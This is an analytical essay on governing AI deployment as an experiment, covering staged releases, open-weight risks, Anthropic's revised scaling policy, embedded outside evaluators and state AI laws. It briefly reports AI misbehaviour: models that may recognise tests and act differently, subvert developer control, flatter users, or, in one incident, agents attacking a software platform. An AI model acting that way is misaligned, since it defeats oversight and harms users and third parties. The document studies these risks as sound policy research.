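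Shared technology adds another risk. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that safety failures may be connected when many products use the same underlying model. Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on an AI system with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital a year is in trouble and the others can take its patients. If they all run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same, but all 100 hospitals fail together about once a century and none can take the others' patients.

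Most of the evidence for this route is about simpler machines. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were still relatively rare and mostly confined to controlled settings such as warehouses. They called for simulations and for studies of how well those simulations match practice.

### Institutions that lose the ability to correct course

Institutions can usually recover from mistakes as long as people can vote, strike, sue or stop buying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken these powers without a sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. Wages make up around 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%.

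If AI does most of the work more cheaply, companies that keep employing people will lose out to those that don't. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. By then the companies also have more money to influence politics, which makes them harder to regulate. The institutions that might have corrected one another have all weakened together. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually become irreversible and even lead to human extinction.

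This is an argument about incentives, and no country has gone through the whole process. The figures for wages and spending show how much economies depend on people now, but they don't show that this dependence will end. Workers' share of income has stayed close to 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, but AI could replace them at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that governments would fail to tax and redistribute the gains while voters could still force them to.

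*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because AI companies need working courts, power grids and supply chains. If institutions decayed badly enough, AI development might slow too. That could give people time to respond, though responding would be harder in a decaying society.

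### Gradual release and time to adapt

OpenAI's main answer to the danger of a single irreversible mistake is to release increasingly capable models one after another. The company argued in a 2023 statement of its plans that this lets people and governments get used to the technology and discover its problems while the stakes are low. A developer that kept its work secret and then released something far more powerful would leave society with only one chance to get it right.

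The argument is strongest for problems that appear quickly and disappear when the developer withdraws the model. For example, OpenAI began restoring the old version of GPT-4o within four days of releasing the sycophantic update. The argument is much weaker for harms like those of leaded petrol, because several further models could be in use before anyone noticed the harm. OpenAI also earns money from releasing models, so the argument supports what it would want to do anyway. It conceded that the balance of benefits and harms could shift as models became more powerful, and said it would then change its approach.

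In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the time available for preparation an *adaptation buffer*. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability usually needs a great deal of money, but the cost then falls until many others can reach it too. Toner argued that keeping the capability from everyone else will become increasingly hard, so governments should use the interval to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If the first such model costs $100 million, the cost of matching it would reach $1 million in about four years if it fell by two thirds each year, or in two years if it fell by nine tenths each year.

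Officials often prefer to wait for better evidence before using a buffer, but Kolt and colleagues argue that waiting can defeat its purpose. Closing a border may stop an epidemic early on, when little is known about the disease, but achieve almost nothing once the disease has spread and everyone agrees it is dangerous. Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators have the means to act early and on a large scale, and that they adjust the rules as they learn more.

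### Finding a reversible stand-in

Walters's more practical advice for irreversible steps is to look for a reversible trial that imitates them. On the Hudson River, for example, the operators could have stopped the synchronised refuelling shutdowns at any time, whereas cooling towers would have been effectively permanent. Walters considers such a trial better than relying on a model to predict the effects of an irreversible step.

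The stand-in only has to resemble the real step closely enough, but it can be hard to judge whether it does. A year with fewer dead larvae might show whether more young fish survive, but not what would happen after 30 such years. The proposed salmon pilot on the Fraser had a similar flaw because it was too small to show recolonisation.

Releasing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is one of the clearest examples of an irreversible AI decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it, restrict it or switch it off. Once others have downloaded the weights, they can copy them, run them privately and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly online. If a developer releases the weights of the world's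 most capable model, the adaptation buffer for its capabilities shrinks to almost nothing.

The permanence also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model in detail, and people who build on it needn't fear that a company will withdraw it.

A developer can release a model's weights later but can't take them back, so waiting has value because it keeps both options open. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 20 units, with a 10% chance of also enabling harm worth 100. Releasing now has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10, which looks worthwhile. Suppose the developer instead runs the model on its own computers for a year, which reduces the benefits of release to 17, and then releases the weights only if no danger appears. The expected value is 13.6 if the year has an 80% chance of revealing a danger that exists, but 7 if it has no chance of revealing one. Waiting is better than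 releasing now only if that chance is above about 36%, so it does little good against the hidden problems that worry Wentworth most.

The developer can improve those odds by trying what others would do with the weights before releasing them. Before releasing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This was a good stand-in for misuse after release, because OpenAI could delete the dangerous version afterwards. But OpenAI tested only the retraining methods available at the time, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can try again with better methods.

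## Is AI deployment run as an experiment?

OpenAI could find out what attackers might do with its open-weight models by playing the attacker itself. It has no such shortcut for finding out how people will behave after years of using a model. Developers say they learn this by releasing models gradually, and adaptive management offers a standard for judging whether they do. A programme that is meant to learn from its own decisions needs four things:

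1. rival explanations, written down in advance, of how the world will respond
2. actions whose results would differ depending on which explanation is right
3. monitoring that would pick up the difference
4. a rule, also set in advance, about what will change as a result

### The release of Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a class of models called Mythos. It considered them so good at finding security flaws that it first gave access only to selected organisations, which could use them to fix software. Early in June it offered a newer version, Mythos 5, to vetted organisations and released another, Fable 5, to everyone else. Fable 5 had extra guardrails, and if a request looked harmful, the system passed it to an older model. On 12 June Anthropic shut off access to both models because the Trump administration had put export controls on them. Masnick reported on Techdirt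 that the trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way round the guardrails, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Anthropic announced newer versions of both models in November.

The staging relied on a prediction that defenders with a head start would fix flaws before attackers could find them. There are at least two rival predictions. Maintainers might be unable to keep up, and early access would then produce a long list of known but unfixed flaws. Or each fix might show attackers where the flaw had been, leaving organisations that are slow to update worse off than before. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the staging, but didn't list rival predictions or say what observation would count against each.

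The release did create a contrast between organisations with early access and everyone else. But Anthropic chose organisations that could make good use of the model, and they would probably have fixed their flaws faster even without it. Choosing randomly among suitable organisations would remove that bias. A second problem would remain, because many organisations run the same software and a fix made by one protects the others.

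A better experiment would randomise which software projects the model searched first. Suppose it searched 500 projects in April and another 500 in October, and attackers normally exploit a flaw in 1% of projects in six months. By October, attackers would have exploited flaws in about five of the projects still waiting. If the search halved the risk, they would have done so in two or three of the projects searched in April, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each group would need about 2,400 projects for the difference to be twice its standard error. An independent search of both groups at the end of the six months, counting the serious flaws that remained, would need far fewer projects. The experiment would not have delayed the release, because Anthropic was already releasing the model in stages.

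Anthropic monitored the deployment better than it designed it. Its public ledger of flaws gives direct evidence on whether maintainers can keep up, but it can't show whether organisations that were slow to update suffered more attacks. On the fourth requirement, export controls determined when access ended, rather than a rule Anthropic had set for itself.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic once had something close to such a rule. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

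Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this approach. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company now promises to implement safeguards and publish its evaluations, instead of promising to stop at specific danger thresholds. The policy provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review, and an appendix sets out commitments relating to competitors.

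The Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, and that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. The employee acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

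The argument about competitors has some merit, because one company's pause may do little to reduce the total risk if several rivals are only a few months behind. But the pause rule also let outsiders compare the company's conduct with a commitment it had made in advance. It is much harder to tell whether a company has failed at "responsible development". And if a company would continue whatever its tests showed, the tests can still help it improve its safeguards, but they can't affect the largest decision, which is whether to continue.

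Some of the new goals are also easier to meet than to learn from. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how its safeguards could improve. Later that month it strengthened outside scrutiny by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the same main parts.

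### A threshold that is hard to measure

A difficult case soon arose under the new policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall figure above 2 was still plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

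METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks on its own assessment, using internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

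A rule triggered by a doubling is of little use when the estimates vary this widely. The fisheries scientists who reported a narrow range to protect their quota had the same difficulty, though here the company that makes the estimate is also the one that a high estimate would hurt. One remedy is to base the rule on the probability of a doubling. Suppose the best estimate is 1.9 and its standard error is 0.4. A rule that acts when the best estimate reaches 2 would do nothing. But there is a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds 2, so a rule that acts once this chance reaches 20% would already have acted.

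The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It based this on judgement rather than a trial in which some teams worked without AI, and the possible causes had changed together. Outsiders can't repeat the judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

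### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst failures could occur while a company uses an unreleased model internally. A test just before release could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

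In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR isn't paid for the work and doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their employees, according to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

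Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had rejected that comparison when Amodei first made it, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The last point seems the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold within weeks of receiving its new access, which is some evidence that it can be independent when it matters.

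OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers work by four outside groups. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar problems.

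The fourth group, Apollo Research, comes closest to testing written hypotheses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
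- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, the company could detect it.

Each of these could turn out to be false, and an outsider will look for the evidence. But all four concern the model and the company, so a chatbot could satisfy them while gradually leading its users to withdraw from their friends.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more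 restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers the four groups well chosen and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely heavily on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

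The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's evidence. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak, and an employee can break a rule while raising a valid concern. But other employees will act on what they think happened. If they believe that talking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will hear less and won't be able to tell whether a year with few reports was safe.

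In the embedded assessments, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

California law protects employees who report catastrophic risks to government authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who speaks to one may have less protection than someone who goes to the attorney general.

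### What the law collects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

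These rules make companies more accountable, but they provide little evidence about what causes incidents. Suppose developers report 12 serious incidents one year and 24 the next. If people used the systems three times as much in the second year, the rate fell by a third. If the companies also became better at detecting incidents, the true rate may have fallen further. Incident reports are most useful for discovering kinds of failure nobody had considered, which a trial designed around known explanations would miss.

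A framework records what a company intends to do, and an audit can check whether the company did it. But the company writes the framework and can change it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a major change has to publish the new version and justify it. The law would therefore make a decision like Anthropic's public, but would not prevent it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to providing for experiments. It requires member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company can develop and test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. As passed in 2024, the Act gave each country until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one, but European institutions negotiated a postponement during 2026. The Act also permits tests of certain high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, with one possible extension of the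 same length. Participants usually have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The next table sets out what each practice could reveal about how people and institutions respond to an AI system.

| Practice | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | That something went wrong, but not how often it would have happened anyway |
| Frameworks and audits | What a company promised and whether it kept its word |
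| Embedded assessments | How models and safeguards behave inside the company |
| Staged release to chosen users | What changed after release, mixed with drift and with differences between early and late users |
| Staged release in random order | The effect on early users, apart from any effect that spreads to those still waiting |
| EU sandbox or real-world test | The effect on participants, if the plan includes a comparison group |

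Only the last two could distinguish a response to the AI from drift, and the Act does not guarantee that a sandbox plan will include a comparison group. Six months is also too short to observe slower responses, such as a change in how pupils learn to write.

### How little causal evidence there is

Education was among the fastest areas to adopt AI. A Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 of them, about 3%, could test cause and effect (Education Week, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

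Researchers have run good trials of some AI deployments. In a study of about 40,000 patient visits, published in 2025, a chain of clinics in Nairobi randomly gave some of its clinicians an AI tool that checked their decisions. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Over time, these clinicians also triggered fewer of the tool's serious warnings, apparently because they had learned from earlier ones. This was a beneficial response to deployment, though patients' reports of whether they felt better showed no clear difference.

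In an experiment that Eleanor Dillon and colleagues reported in 2025, randomly chosen workers at 66 companies were given an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the amount and mix of their work did not detectably change. This may be because workers can answer email faster on their own but can't reorganise a team's work unless the whole team changes. A trial that gives the assistant to individuals can't test the effect of a whole team changing how it works.

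It is also becoming harder to find people willing to work without AI. In an experiment METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those on which AI helped least, so the new results understated its benefit. Each year of general use makes this kind of comparison harder, which is a reason to randomise early in a release.

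AI companies constantly run randomised A/B tests. Most measure ratings and usage over days or weeks, and OpenAI's test of its sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed that such measures can reveal little about harm.

### Borrowing from environmental management

Several researchers have proposed managing AI the way ecologists propose managing rivers. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, contrast slow, static laws made by a few people with rules that change quickly and involve many groups. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had to add provisions for general-purpose models halfway through the negotiations. The Act identifies the riskiest of those models partly by whether their training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Reuel and Undheim object that better algorithms could produce equally powerful models with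 less computation, and that developers could design their products to stay below the threshold. They also say the Act has no provision for updating the threshold, but the Act does allow the European Commission to change it.

Kolt and colleagues compare how four frameworks can change:

- The US standards agency NIST calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document" and plans regular reviews.
- China issued interim rules for generative AI in 2023, expecting a fuller law to replace them.
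- A US executive order of 2023 left much to the discretion of agencies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- The EU's Act is difficult to amend as a whole, but officials can change certain provisions and supplement it with a code of practice.

None of the four specifies what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything and open-ended standards let regulators respond to surprises. But such standards also leave more room for argument over uncertain data. The fixed quota rule for southern bluefin tuna reduced that kind of argument. AI has no single measure comparable to the size of a tuna stock, so a formula for the whole field would probably fail. Regulators could still set rules for narrower matters, such as how long a company may leave a known jailbreak unfixed.

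Both proposals are also mostly passive, since neither relies on deliberately varying the rules to find out which work. Reuel and Undheim cite public health and climate policy as successes for the approach, but the record in fisheries and river management is less encouraging, because few projects that claimed to manage adaptively ever published monitoring data. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge several dangers, including too little oversight and *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Capture is a serious danger for AI because most of the expertise is inside the companies, and rules that are easy to revise are also easier to lobby against.

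Another difficulty is that trials are slow. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening began enrolling women in 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Among more than 100,000 women, 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the comparison group developed cancer between screenings, so the AI was at least as safe as standard practice. The result is valuable, but by then hospitals could buy newer systems that the trial had not tested. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that persist across models, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users or a tutor gives complete answers.

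Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early because harm can multiply during a delay. If a harm doubles every two months, waiting a year makes it 64 times as large, while the burden of extra safeguards grows only in proportion to the time they are in place. This argument depends on the harm multiplying, and regulators often won't know at the start whether it will. If the harm would have stayed small, the burden of the safeguards may outweigh the harm they prevent.

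Competition makes it harder for companies to pause deployment than to run experiments. A company that stops for a year may lose its market, but one that already releases a model in stages can randomize the order in which people get it with almost no delay. Measuring long-term effects is harder because some people have to go without the model for longer, and their employers may buy a rival's. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring all the leading companies to use the same schedule, though the requirement would also need to cover foreign companies and open-weight models.

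The remaining objection is that the public never agreed to take part. European law usually requires consent for a supervised test of a high-risk system, but a company can release a general chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without asking them to join a study. Releasing it to everyone at once doesn't reduce the risk to them, and it makes the effects harder to learn from. Individual consent can't fully solve this, because AI also affects people who never use it, such as a volunteer software maintainer who suddenly receives hundreds of reports of flaws. Decisions that affect non-users need some form of public approval. The researchers at the Great Barrier Reef obtained it over eight years, through public meetings and an act of parliament.
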